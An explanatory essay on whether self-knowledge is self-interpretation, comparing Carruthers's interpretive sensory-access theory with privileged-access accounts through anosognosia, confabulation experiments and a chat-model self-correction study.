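# Judging others better than oneself, and whether self-knowledge is self-interpretation

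## What is meant by self-interpretation, privileged access and a third-person advantage

In philosophy, self-knowledge is a person's knowledge of her own mental states, such as what she feels, thinks, believes or wants. Philosophers disagree about how people get it. Some hold that each person has a way of knowing her own mind that nobody else has. Others hold that people infer their own thoughts from evidence, much as they infer other people's. Neurologists and, more recently, researchers on language models have reported findings that seem to bear on the question, and two cases illustrate them.

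In 1996 Vilayanur Ramachandran and Diane Rogers-Ramachandran described three women in their late seventies whom strokes had paralysed on the left side. According to Scientific American's *Mind Over Body*, all three said they could walk and use their left hand, even while sitting in front of a mirror. The researchers then had each woman watch another person who did not move his left arm on command, and asked her whether he was moving it properly. One woman seemed surprised at the question and said, "of course he is paralyzed; he is not moving his arm." The other two said he was moving it well, so only one of the three judged the other person more accurately than herself.

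In the other case, from *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same wrong answer to a sum in two places in a conversation with a chat model. When "The answer is 3" appeared as the model's own reply to the question of what 1 + 1 is, the model ended its turn without adding anything. When the same words appeared at the end of the user's message, the model replied that they were incorrect and gave the answer 2.

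Theories of self-knowledge concern a person's own thoughts and attitudes. A paralysed arm and a wrong sum are not thoughts or attitudes, so these two cases are not by themselves evidence about self-knowledge.

### Anosognosia and conversational roles

The three women had anosognosia for hemiplegia. Hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) defines anosognosia as a lack or reduction of awareness of one's own disorder. The neurologist Babinski coined the term in 1914 for two patients with a stroke in the right half of the brain who seemed not to know that their left limbs were paralysed. Neurologists have since extended it to other losses, including partial blindness and impaired language, according to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere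 lesions*.

Patients with the hemiplegic form say that they can raise the arm, walk or climb stairs. Some fail to make a movement in front of the examiner and then claim that they made it. A widely known scale grades the condition by how much prompting a patient needs to acknowledge the paralysis. A patient who mentions it when the doctor asks in general terms about her complaints scores 0, and one who does not acknowledge it even after the doctor demonstrates it scores 3. Estimates of how many patients have the condition run from 15 to 54 per cent, depending on how it is assessed. It often fades within a few weeks of the stroke. "Denial" is a loose term for the condition, because patients' answers vary with the question and the moment. Beccherle and colleagues point out that a patient may answer appropriately and then deny the deficit a few moments later, or admit that the hand is hard to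 move and still say that she manages her daily activities without trouble.

In the other case, a chat model's "self" is defined by labels. The model receives the whole conversation as one run of text, with markers at the start and end of each contribution. The opening marker includes a label that shows whether the text belongs to the user, the model or a tool. An experimenter who controls the input can write a sentence into the model's turn and let the model continue from there. An error introduced this way is a planted error, as opposed to one the model made itself. The label therefore shows whose turn the text is in, which is usually but not always the same as who wrote it.

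### Two views of self-knowledge

On one view, people know their own minds by self-interpretation. They infer their own mental states from evidence, as they infer other people's. Psychologists call the general ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states from evidence "mindreading". The philosopher Gilbert Ryle suggested in 1949 that self-knowledge differs from knowledge of others at most in degree, since each of us is always present to observe our own behaviour. A current version of the view is Carruthers's interpretive sensory-access (ISA) theory, in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*. On this theory, we know both other people's thoughts and our own through a single mindreading system, whose only inputs are perception and imagery.

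On the other view, people have privileged access to their own states, meaning they can know them in a way that no outside observer can. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) give the example of hunger in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, whereas others have to go by your face, your words or physiological measurements. In psychology, the view often takes the form of a self-monitoring account, on which a separate mechanism detects one's own mental states directly. This account makes brain damage interesting to philosophers, because if there is one mechanism for knowing one's own mind and another for knowing other people's, a stroke might impair one and spare the other. Neuropsychologists call this a dissociation, and often take it as a sign that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms.

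### A special route and greater accuracy

The phrase "privileged access" usually combines two claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) separates the claim that self-knowledge is especially secure from the claim that a person acquires it, at least sometimes, by a method that only she can use. The first claim is about how often, or how surely, she is right about her own mind.

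Having exclusive access to one's own mind and being more accurate about it than others are do not imply each other. A carelessly kept diary, in a code only its writer can read, gives her an exclusive source that misleads her. Conversely, Ryle's observer of her own behaviour has no special method, but she may be more accurate about herself than anyone else is because she has watched for longer. Alex Byrne makes the same distinction in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), though his labels can be confusing. He uses "privileged" for the greater likelihood of being right and calls the exclusive method "peculiar" access. It is clearer to use "privileged access" for the exclusive route, whether or not it is accurate, and to refer to accuracy separately.

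Fernández, a philosopher who commented on Carruthers's essay, accepted that people make many mistakes about their own attitudes, and that enough such mistakes would undermine the special authority of self-knowledge. But he denied that they would show that people use the same procedure on themselves as on others, because two different procedures can both go wrong. Carruthers replied that authority in the philosophers' sense requires more than greater accuracy. It requires that other people cannot normally overrule what someone reports about her own mind. Someone who is right about herself 25 per cent of the time and about others 20 per cent of the time does not have such authority. Carruthers considers it "plainly empirical and entirely open" whether people are somewhat more reliable about themselves than about others.

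A finding that somebody judges others more accurately than herself counts directly against the claim that people are always the better judges of themselves. It counts against the claim of an exclusive route to self-knowledge only with further argument, because a patient may have such a route that the stroke has damaged.

Georges Rey, another philosopher who answered Carruthers, pointed out that having a special process for reading one's own mind is separate from having special data about it. Carruthers grants that some data are private, since nobody else hears my inner speech or sees my mental images. On his theory, however, I must interpret them as I would interpret another person's remarks. Rey thinks there are further data, internal tags that mental processes attach to their products, much as a computer marks one file as a document and another as a photograph. On that proposal, a person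 could interpret all the time and still have privileged access.

The distinction is easier to state exactly for language models, because an experimenter can specify what an outsider sees. For Aoki and colleagues, strict privileged access to a quantity requires that an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity, and that the model can use it because its internal states encode it. Under this definition, a correct self-report is not enough. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) illustrates this with sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A model might report its temperature correctly by judging the style of its own sentences, as any reader could, in which case the report would not be evidence of introspection.

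### Knowing one's mind and knowing one's errors

Byrne notes that knowing one's weight or height does not count as self-knowledge in the intended sense. Whether one's arm went up is likewise a fact about one's body, which anyone in the room can check. Whether 1 + 1 is 3 is not a fact about oneself. A defender of privileged access can therefore accept everything reported about the woman and the chat model without changing their view.

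Suppose a patient with anosognosia says, "I believe that I can lift my left arm." Her report is true even though the belief is false. On the account that Byrne defends, people normally find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is so, and then move from "it is so" to "I believe that it is so". That conclusion is true even when the starting point is false. A man who trusts his fortune-teller may be wrong that he will meet a beautiful stranger, but he still knows that he believes it. By the same reasoning, the patient may know her beliefs about her arm as well as her doctor knows his own.

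Judgments such as "I moved my arm" and "I got that right" connect the cases to the theories. A patient who tries to lift her arm, for example, has an intention, which is a mental state of the kind the theories cover. She may be right that she tried but wrong that the arm rose. To conclude that she moved it, she has to combine the intention with what she felt, saw and remembers. Philosophers ask what evidence people use to form beliefs about their own beliefs, and whether people reach those beliefs with the system they use to judge others. The same questions apply to her conclusion.

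Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, examined 64 stroke patients with hemiplegia and concluded that not noticing a failed movement as it happens is a separate deficit from being unaware that one is paralysed. Some patients noticed the failure but soon forgot it. So a patient may correctly judge that her arm did not move just now and still believe that she can move it.

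The connection to self-knowledge is looser in the chat model's case. "I got that right" would be a judgment about its own answer, but in Tsui's example the model stops without making one. It is at least as likely that the model did no checking as that it judged the answer correct. The uncorrected sum bears on self-knowledge only if looking for errors in one's own text has something important in common with finding out what one thinks. If Carruthers is right, there is a case for that premise, since he holds that people learn their own thoughts partly by interpreting their own speech. Without his theory or a similar one, the example shows something about proofreading but not about self-knowledge.

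### Three findings under one name

A third-person advantage is more accurate judgment of an error or deficit when it belongs, or seems to belong, to someone else. Researchers use this or a similar term for three kinds of finding, which differ in how much stays the same between the first-person and third-person judgments. This determines whether a difference in accuracy can count as a self-specific blind spot, a failure to detect in oneself what one detects in others *from comparable evidence*.

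One kind of third-person advantage is judging another person's deficit better than one's own, as the Ramachandrans' patient did. Her two judgments had little in common. She could only see the other person's arm, but for her own she also had sensation, or the lack of it, and a lifetime's memory of the arm working. According to Scientific American's report, the questions also differed. The researchers asked her whether she *could* use her own hand, and whether the other person *was* moving his arm properly. In one of the three tests, the other person was a healthy student pretending to be paralysed. Her correct answer about the other person rules out the explanation that she had lost the idea of paralysis or the ability to recognise it by sight. It leaves open whether she would have judged herself correctly from evidence as plain as what she had about him.

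Another kind of third-person advantage is judging one's own deficit better from outside, where the outside view may be literal or only verbal. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* describes two patients, one 15 days and the other 89 days after a stroke, who regained awareness of their paralysis after watching themselves on video. The video gave them different evidence, since it showed them from across the room and they watched it when they were not trying to move. Anosognosia also fluctuates, so one needs some assurance that the patients would not have regained awareness at that moment anyway.

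The verbal sort is more closely matched. Marcel and colleagues asked patients to rate from 0 to 10 how well they could do two-handed tasks, such as tying a knot, in their present state and compared with their normal ability. They then asked patients to rate the examiner instead: "If I were in your present state, how well would I be able to" do it? The paralysis, the task and the scale are the same in both versions, and the patient has learnt nothing new in between. Some patients who overrated themselves did not overrate the examiner. The versions still differ in whose performance the patient has to imagine, and she may use different knowledge for each, perhaps habit for herself and general knowledge of strokes for the examiner. Clinicians also class as "third-person" a much less well matched question, in which the examiner tells the patient that the doctors have found some paralysis in her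 arm and asks whether she agrees. A patient who says yes may have changed her mind or may merely be deferring to the doctors.

The last kind is judging the same item better when it is credited to someone else, as in the 1 + 1 example. The error is the same word for word in both versions, so a better view of it can't explain the difference. But the error's label and position change together. In the user's version, a marker that opens the model's turn comes between the error and what the model writes next, so the model is starting a reply. In the other version, it is continuing its own turn. Tsui could not vary label and position separately, so he limits his claims to conversational role and makes none about authorship.

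Tsui got this close match by planting the error in both places, so the "own" error was not one the model had made. He used planted errors because a model that leaves its own mistake standing may not know enough to recognize it, and planting errors that the model demonstrably can correct removes that doubt. But a person makes her ordinary errors about herself, often for reasons that still seem good to her when she looks again, and a planted "3" has no such reasons behind it.

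## How self-interpretation is supposed to work

Carruthers built the ISA theory to explain how people know their current thoughts, chiefly their judgments and decisions. *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will* (Rimkevičius, 2019) defines a judgment as the event in which someone finishes reasoning about what is the case and forms a belief, and a decision as the event in which someone finishes reasoning about what to do and forms an intention. Beliefs and intentions last, even during sleep. In the preface to *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Carruthers explains that he concentrates on the momentary events because nearly everyone agrees that people know their lasting attitudes through them. He leaves out knowledge of one's own character and abilities, since common sense already allows that friends may know these better. His subject is the kind of self-knowledge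 that seems almost trivial, such as knowing that one has just decided to go home.

### From evidence to a belief about oneself

A smoker has been thinking about his habit and now believes that he has decided to quit. On the ISA theory, his mindreading system receives only what his senses and imagination supply. The decision itself never reaches that system, so he cannot simply have noticed it, as we would naturally suppose. What the system receives includes what he sees and hears, the position and movement of his body, sensations such as a tight stomach, and mental images, including inner speech. According to Carruthers, when a person attends to sensory information of this kind, the brain makes it available to many systems at once, including the mindreading system.

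The smoker's evidence might be a sentence in his head, "I'll stop smoking", a picture of himself refusing a cigarette, a feeling of relief and a memory of what he was just thinking. Carruthers calls a process interpretive if it draws on information about a person's circumstances, behaviour and recent mental life, because we have to rely on the same information to interpret other people.

Carruthers argues that the smoker does not hear himself decide, because the inner sentence is not itself the decision (Peters 2014, *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*). A decision settles the matter and leads to action. The sentence leads the smoker to throw away his cigarettes only if he understands the words, takes them to be about himself and has decided to do as they say. So his action comes from attitudes of which he is not conscious. The sentence is a sign of those attitudes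 to him, as it would be to his wife if he said it aloud.

The system draws conclusions from the evidence using an everyday theory of how minds work, usually without the person noticing. In Rimkevičius's example, someone sees a friend spend longer on one game than on another and infers that he likes it more, using the rule that people spend more time on games they like. She would withdraw the conclusion if she learned that somebody had asked him to pretend. On the ISA theory, she applies the same rule to herself and may go wrong in the same way.

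In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) makes an exception for perceptions and mental images, which he accepts people know by introspection. This helps them know two kinds of attitude, perceptual judgments and felt desires. When a woman sees a cat on the mat, the experience plays almost the same role as the judgment that a cat is there, so she needs no interpretation to know that she thinks so. When she wants to take one picture home rather than another, she can reliably report which picture it is and that the feeling is pleasant. She may still be wrong about what attracts her to the picture or whether she will like it next week.

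Carruthers also claims that the mindreading system evolved for understanding other people, and that humans later began using it on themselves. Rimkevičius points out that the rest of the theory could be true even if this claim were false, because it describes how the system originated and the other claims describe how it works now.

### Why the conclusion feels direct

If people interpret themselves all the time, they ought to notice it sometimes. Carruthers explains why they do not by proposing that the mindreading system contains two rules: anyone who thinks she is in a mental state is in it, and anyone who thinks she is not in it is not. The rules are useful shortcuts with other people, since they allow a listener to take "I'm angry" at face value. But when a person applies them to herself, they leave no room for error, so she is at first baffled if she asks whether she might be wrong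 about what she believes.

The rules also affect how much checking an interpretation gets. When we listen to another person, we quickly form a first interpretation of what he means. If it has little support, if another interpretation competes with it, or if a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, we look for more evidence and become aware that we are interpreting. With our own speech, Carruthers suggests, the first interpretation almost always stands, because the system treats its access to the mind it belongs to as direct and so nothing prompts further checking. If he is right, a single system could check other people's words more closely than our own, even though it interprets both by the same principles.

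Carruthers supports the two rules by asking which shortcuts a system for interpreting behaviour could be expected to contain. This is weaker support than an experiment that detected the rules at work would provide. Byrne objects that the rules would explain why people feel they cannot be mistaken about their own minds, but not a belief that we know our minds without interpretation. Someone could have uninterpreted access that was often wrong. Byrne also doubts that ordinary people have any opinion on whether their access involves interpretation. If they don't, Carruthers has less to explain away.

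### Ryle, Bem and Gopnik

Ryle thought that people's extra information about themselves does not always give them the advantage, since some things are easier to find out about another person. He counted silent speech to oneself as something we can overhear. Readers often miss this and take him to mean that we learn our thoughts only by watching our outward behaviour, which sounds absurd when one is sitting still and thinking about the weather. Carruthers keeps Ryle's idea about silent speech but disagrees with him about sensations, which need no interpretation on the ISA theory.

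The psychologist Daryl Bem came to a similar view in 1967 from experiments on what other psychologists called cognitive dissonance. People paid a little to say something they did not believe later reported believing it more than people paid well to say it. The usual explanation was that the inconsistency made them uncomfortable, so they changed their minds to relieve the discomfort. Bem proposed that they had reasoned as a bystander would, concluding that they must believe what they said because they hadn't said it for the money. When he described a participant's situation to other people and asked them to estimate the participant's attitude, their estimates followed the same pattern as the participants' own reports.

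The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argued from children's mistakes that people lack introspection for every kind of mental state, including perceptions. A three-year-old who opens a sweet box and finds pencils inside will often say that another child, who has not looked, will expect pencils. Asked what she herself thought before the box was opened, she often says pencils again, though the question should be easy if she could simply look up her earlier belief. In the preface hosted by the University of Maryland, Carruthers calls Gopnik's conclusion too strong. He thinks the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Wegner err the other way, because they stress interpretation but still allow introspection of many kinds of thought.

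### Accounts that give self-knowledge its own route

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed the best-known self-monitoring account in 2003. In their account, a simple mechanism takes a belief that a person already has, such as that it is raining, puts "I believe that" in front of it and stores the result as a new belief. This requires no theory of mind and no evidence about behaviour. Nichols and Stich think that people use a separate process to explain why they have a belief or predict what they will do, and that this process draws on the same knowledge about minds that they apply to others.

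This is one version of an older idea, the inner-sense theory, which holds that a person detects her own mental states by something like perception. Locke held a version of it, and David Armstrong revived it in the twentieth century. Alvin Goldman's version reverses Carruthers's order of explanation by making mindreading depend on self-knowledge. He holds that we understand other people by imagining ourselves in their place and then using introspection to tell what we would think or want there.

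On the transparency view, people need no mechanism for detecting mental states, because they find out what they think by looking at the world. In Gareth Evans's standard example, when you are asked whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider international affairs rather than examine your own mind. Byrne turns this into the rule described earlier, by which people use their ordinary powers of reasoning to move from "it is so" to "I believe that it is so". Richard Moran stresses that the person who considers the question is making up her mind, and thinks that her authority over the answer comes from that. (Carruthers uses "transparent" in a different sense, for any access without interpretation.) Rimkevičius illustrates the disagreement with a nod. If someone suggests going out and I feel myself nod, the nod is good evidence on the ISA theory that I have decided to go, but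 it is irrelevant on the transparency view because the decision is not about the nod.

Some philosophers hold that having an attitude and believing that one has it are parts of one mental state, rather than two states that need to be connected. Rimkevičius calls this the constitutive theory. Johannes Roessler, for example, holds that the belief about the attitude is usually implicit, and that a person may have to make it explicit before she can report it.

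Other accounts are mixed. Nichols and Stich and Goldman accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, and Carruthers calls such theories "dual method". Quassim Cassam distinguishes trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe it is raining, from substantial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you are an agreeable person. Substantial self-knowledge requires evidence, including evidence of how one has behaved. Cassam considers inference a main source of self-knowledge but does not claim that it is the only one. Rimkevičius counts him as an ally of Carruthers. But a philosopher could accept everything Cassam says about substantial self-knowledge and still believe in direct access to passing thoughts, which are the subject of the ISA theory.

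### Six predictions

Carruthers derives six predictions from the ISA theory. The table compares each with what we would expect if a separate mechanism detected one's own mental states.

| Subject | ISA theory | Separate mechanism for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory cues | Nobody attributes a thought to herself without some relevant sensation or image to go on | People sometimes know a thought without any such cue |
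| Child development | Children become able to attribute a given attitude to themselves and to others together | The two abilities can appear at different ages |
| Damage and brain activity | Damage that impairs one ability impairs the other, and both use the same brain regions | One ability can fail while the other survives |
| Monitoring and control | Without training, people monitor their thoughts unreliably and control them by indirect means, such as repeating a phrase | People monitor their thoughts well and control them directly |
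| Misleading cues | Cues that would mislead us about another person mislead us about ourselves | Such cues alone do not produce errors |
| Other animals | A species that can attribute an attitude to others can attribute it to itself, and the reverse | Some species may know their own attitudes and nobody else's |

In *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, Rimkevičius (2020) checked the theory's predictions against research from the decade after Carruthers introduced it, and concluded that the theory had held up well. The record is more mixed. People disagree about whether the evidence on autism and brain activity, which bears on the third row of the table, supports the theory.

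Reports of what the psychologist Russell Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking challenge the claim in the first row. Hurlburt's participants carry a beeper that sounds at unpredictable moments, and they then report what they were experiencing just before it. Some report definite thoughts without words or images. Carruthers replies that the cues were there but the participants missed or forgot them, partly because the beep itself drove them out. He adds that some people never report such thoughts and that others withdraw their reports. This may be right, but unnoticed cues are hard to test for, and if a defender can always appeal to them, Hurlburt's method is unlikely to refute the claim.

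Rey bases an objection on the same prediction, using the case of a sleepless man in bed. The man has an ache in his leg, an advertising jingle and images of Paris in his head, and a sudden memory of a trivial encounter with a neighbour. It would be hard to infer much from these alone, yet he is confident that he is looking forward to Paris, resents the neighbour and wishes the jingle would stop. Rimkevičius answers with a pilot study in which people resting in a scanner reported no fewer sensory cues than usual, though he warns that the sample was very small. Even with a large sample, the result would answer only half of the objection, because Rey grants that there are images and sensations in such cases but doubts that they are enough to determine which attitude a person has.

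Defenders of separate mechanisms cite studies in which young children could report their own knowledge before they could report other people's. Carruthers replies that the two questions were not equally hard, because the children remembered what they had seen but had to infer what the other person had seen. But his own dates don't fit the theory well, because he puts understanding of other people's false beliefs at around 12 to 18 months and understanding of one's own at four years. Rimkevičius accepts such gaps if the tests make different demands, for instance on language. When both tests use speech, children pass both at about four years. Some of the studies that found the earlier understanding in infants have since failed to replicate.

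Rimkevičius himself considers great apes the most significant new challenge to the theory. When apes in an experiment could help a person, they acted differently depending on whether the person's belief was true or false, but nobody has shown that apes can attribute false beliefs to themselves. He suggests that a species might take some time to start applying mindreading to itself, and that the evolutionary claim matters least to the theory. The first suggestion weakens the prediction, since a delay of unknown length would fit almost any finding about apes.

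On monitoring and control, he cites eleven studies by Wilson and colleagues in which people left alone with their thoughts generally disliked it and found it hard to concentrate. Some gave themselves mild electric shocks that they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. These people had trouble steering their thoughts, but the studies don't show whether they also had trouble knowing what they were thinking.

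### False accounts of one's own reasons

Rimkevičius considers the fifth prediction, about misleading cues, the most distinctive, and most of the argument over the ISA theory concerns it. Confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own thoughts or reasons. In one of the best-known demonstrations, reported in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied it had played any part when the researchers suggested it.

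People who cite a stocking's knit or sheerness as their reason are giving the answer a bystander would give, because those qualities normally make one stocking better than another. Nisbett and Wilson therefore took such answers to come from common beliefs about why people choose things, not from access to the process that produced the choice. But a stocking's position can affect the choice without being something the chooser thought about, so Nichols and Stich can accept the result. On their account, people infer the causes of their attitudes, and the monitoring mechanism gives them knowledge only of which attitudes they have.

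Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested attitudes more directly in a 2005 experiment on what they named choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Shortly afterwards, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had just rejected. Participants noticed at the time in only about 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than about a quarter even when later reports of suspicion were counted. In the rest of these trials, participants explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Hall and colleagues later found similar results with the taste of jam, the smell of tea and answers to a survey on moral questions.

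As Peters summarises Carruthers's use of the experiment, a participant with direct access to what she liked about the first face should have noticed that the second lacked it. Her explanation fitted the photograph in her hand, which an observer would have gone by too. Rimkevičius goes further and counts these as cases of people confirming one decision when they made another. The obvious alternative explanation is that they forgot. The decision was over when the experimenter asked, and someone with perfect access to a decision as she makes it may forget it a few seconds later. The participants certainly reconstructed their reasons, but the design cannot show whether they would also have had to reconstruct the choice at the moment of choosing.

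Carruthers puts most weight on experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion, for example in favour of higher tuition fees. Some sign a form saying that they take part freely, while the experimenter reminds others that they have already agreed. Only those who think they chose freely report a different opinion afterwards, though their arguments are no better than the others'. They seem to be relieving a bad feeling by the first means available. If the experimenter first asks how important the issue is, they call it unimportant and then report their old opinion unchanged. People feel better after reporting a changed opinion, and Carruthers argues that if they knew directly that they still opposed higher fees, they would know that they were lying and feel worse.

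Fernández objected that we don't judge other people this way. We don't attribute beliefs to strangers because doing so makes us feel better, so the experiments may show an error peculiar to self-knowledge. Carruthers answered that the feeling is neither evidence nor a reason. It influences what the person says, and she then hears herself say it and believes it, as she would believe someone else. On this account, the bias enters before the mindreading system interprets her words. The reply is coherent, but it means that the experiments support the ISA theory only if Carruthers is also right about how people choose their words.

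Some of Carruthers's other evidence is weaker than he suggests. In a 1992 study by Brasil-Neto and colleagues, people chose which index finger to lift while the researchers stimulated the part of the brain that controls movement, which biased the choice. Carruthers writes that the participants claimed to have been aware of deciding. Peters found no such claim in the original paper, which reports only that 80 per cent of them were unaware of any effect on their responses. Peters adds that the stimulation may have caused a real urge to move the finger, which participants could then have reported correctly. In another study, surgeons weakly stimulated a neighbouring area of patients' brains, and the patients felt an urge to move a particular part of the body. Stronger stimulation made that part move.

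Even sound cases of confabulation show only that people sometimes interpret themselves without realising it. To show that they always do, Carruthers also argues against dual-method theories, which hold that people sometimes observe their attitudes directly and sometimes infer them. He thinks nobody has explained when people do which in a way that fits the data, since people confabulate even about ordinary thoughts to which they should have been attending. Rey replied that these errors may be failures of attention, just as people who can see may miss something in plain view while watching something else. Refuting a capacity for introspection would require showing that it fails generally, even when people are not distracted. Sophie Keeling suggests instead that people make up sensible reasons for their attitudes because they feel obliged to give them. Rimkevičius answers that people also make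 mistakes about mere causes, where no such obligation applies, and that their explanations of themselves often closely match their explanations of others.

The strongest part of the case for inference is that people go wrong about themselves in the same direction as an outsider would. Occasional failures of direct access would not by themselves be a reason to expect this. But the same pattern would appear if people fall back on inference whenever direct access fails, so the studies count against a pure self-monitoring account more clearly than against a mixed one.

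### Byrne on belief and perception

Byrne admires Carruthers's book but rejects its argument against the transparency view. Carruthers asks how someone could find out that she believes whales are mammals by asking herself whether they are. If the answer comes to her as a sentence in inner speech, he says, the account has turned into a different one, on which people know their beliefs by expressing them. If it comes as a silent judgment, he says, whatever applies the rule "it is so, therefore I believe that it is so" must first receive the information that the judgment has occurred, and that would amount to an inner sense.

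Byrne accepts the silent judgment but denies that an inner sense follows from it. Someone who hears the kettle whistle and concludes that the water is boiling reasons from the whistle, without first having to detect her belief that the kettle is whistling. In the same way, she can reason from the fact that whales are mammals to the conclusion that she believes they are. This seems right as far as it goes, since people reason from their beliefs all the time without thinking about them. But the inference is odd, because the fact that whales are mammals is no evidence about what anybody believes. Byrne has to defend the step on the ground that it reliably leads to a true belief.

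He also questions whether the mindreading system plays the role Carruthers gives it in the easy cases. Carruthers explains how we know what we see with something close to the transparency view. The system receives the information that there is a red tomato over there and produces the thought that I am seeing a red tomato. Byrne points out that one might know about the tomato by holding it, so the information alone does not establish that one sees it. The system, like many others in the mind, has access to facts about the tomato, but that is not access to the fact that one sees it. So nothing yet shows that the mindreading system, rather than some other process of reasoning, produces the conclusion that one sees the tomato.

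Carruthers comes close to the transparency view in his reply to Fernández, who had remarked that he knows he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter without interpreting anything. Carruthers replies that a person asked whether she believes something searches her memory for whether it is true and says what she finds. She does not first form a belief about her belief, but learns what she believes by hearing herself say it. Both sides therefore have her consult the facts, and they differ over whether she must then hear and understand her own words to know what she believes. Fernández also says he knows he has no opinion on whether the number of stars is even. This example is harder for Carruthers, because someone who suspends judgment may have said nothing, aloud or inwardly, from which to learn that she has no opinion.

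### A patient with two disorders

Peters is sympathetic to the ISA theory, but he thinks that one patient with two rare conditions is a problem for it. The patient was troubled by his left hand, which had anarchic hand syndrome. In this syndrome, a hand makes purposeful movements that the person does not intend and cannot control. One woman's left hand put leftover fish bones in her mouth at dinner and then, to her dismay, grabbed the ice cream her brother was licking. The patient also showed utilization behaviour with his right hand, which did not trouble him. People with this condition use whatever objects are in front of them at the wrong time or place, for example by brushing their teeth in a doctor's office, and see nothing odd in it.

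Peters argues that the mindreading system cannot be the only way people know their intentions. If it were, it would have to be either working or broken in this patient. If it were broken, he should have difficulty telling intended movements from unintended ones, yet he correctly disowns what his left hand does. If it were working, he should notice that his right hand's actions do not match his intentions either, but he does not.

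He considers the defence that the system works normally and receives different feelings or images from the two hands. He finds this less plausible because other patients with utilization behaviour seem to have trouble with mindreading. Some have damage in a frontal lobe region that is important for mindreading, and they explain their actions impersonally, with remarks such as "I thought this was the thing to do." Carruthers might blame a fault in the mechanism that compares the expected results of a movement with the actual ones, as he does for patients with schizophrenia who feel that someone else controls their actions. Peters replies that patients with these two hand disorders know the movements are their own and do not feel that anyone is putting thoughts into their heads, so that mechanism seems largely intact.

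Rimkevičius concedes that the case is difficult for the ISA theory, but replies that it is just as difficult for the self-monitoring account. If a separate introspective mechanism has broken down, it is unclear why the patient still accepts the right hand's actions as intended. If mindreading has taken over for that hand, it is unclear why it has not done so for the left. If both mechanisms have broken down, it is unclear how he still knows his other intentions. Rimkevičius also warns against relying heavily on one patient. These replies show at most that the case does not favour the self-monitoring account, and the ISA theory still lacks an explanation of the case.

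The defence that Peters rejects deserves more credit than he gives it, because his evidence of damaged mindreading comes from other patients. This man's reaction to his left hand suggests that his own mindreading was sound. On the ISA theory, the mindreading system has only cues to work from and never compares a movement with the intention itself. If the right hand's movements came with the usual feeling of acting and the left hand's did not, a sound system would accept the right hand's movements as his and disown the left hand's. Nobody has shown that his cues differed in this way, but measuring what he felt in each hand as it moved would test the idea.

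## What a gap between judging oneself and judging others can show

Each account of self-knowledge implies something about whether a person should judge herself more accurately than others judge her. A third-person advantage can therefore help to choose between the accounts, but only to a limited extent, because people can judge themselves less accurately than they judge others for reasons unrelated to how they know their own minds.

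### What each account predicts

On the ISA theory, one interpreting system judges both its owner and other people. When it judges its owner, it has all the evidence an observer has, plus private evidence such as her inner speech and sensations. Extra evidence, used well, cannot make its judgments less accurate on average, since it could ignore that evidence. The ISA theory therefore predicts that people judge themselves at least as well as they judge others.

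Roche, in *A Difficulty for Testing the Inner Sense Theory of Introspection*, reaches the same conclusion. He assumes that people read other minds fairly reliably, and argues that they should read their own at least as reliably, and probably more so, because they have seen far more of their own behaviour. To explain why people would judge others better than themselves, a defender of the ISA theory has to add a further assumption, perhaps that the extra evidence misleads, that a strong prior opinion of oneself outweighs it, or that nothing prompts the mindreading system to examine one's own mind.

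If private access is accurate, people should also judge themselves more accurately than they judge others, especially where there are few outward signs. Finding that they judge others more accurately contradicts this, unless private access doesn't cover what is being judged. A defender of private access can reasonably say that it doesn't cover paralysis, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of introspection excludes even the judgment that one's arms are actually crossed.

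If people have a separate self-monitor that can break, then at first sight we should expect the reverse gap. Nichols and Stich themselves predict that if the monitoring mechanism fails while mindreading still works, a person will judge others correctly and herself wrongly, as the Ramachandrans' patient did.

| Account | Predicted gap | Assumption needed to fit a third-person advantage |
|---|---|---|
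| One interpreter for everybody, with extra evidence about oneself | Self-judgment equally good or better | Something makes the evidence about oneself misleading, outweighs it or keeps it from being examined |
| Accurate private access | Self-judgment better | The access does not cover the thing judged |
| Separate self-monitor that can break | Self-judgment better while the monitor works, worse once it breaks | The monitor has broken and interpretation does not make up for the loss |

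If people judge others better than themselves, that is clearer evidence against accurate access to one's own mind than for a shared interpreter that judges both oneself and others. Accurate access implies that people should not judge themselves worse than others on anything it covers. A shared interpreter is compatible with the gap but gives no reason to expect it. Carruthers's own evidence is that people make similar errors about their own thoughts and other people's. Finding that people judge themselves better would not settle the matter either, because both accurate private access and a shared interpreter with more evidence about oneself predict that result.

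### Why a broken monitor might not show

The prediction about a broken self-monitor is less secure than Nichols and Stich suppose. Roche argues that a person whose monitor failed could still interpret herself, and so would seem nearly normal.

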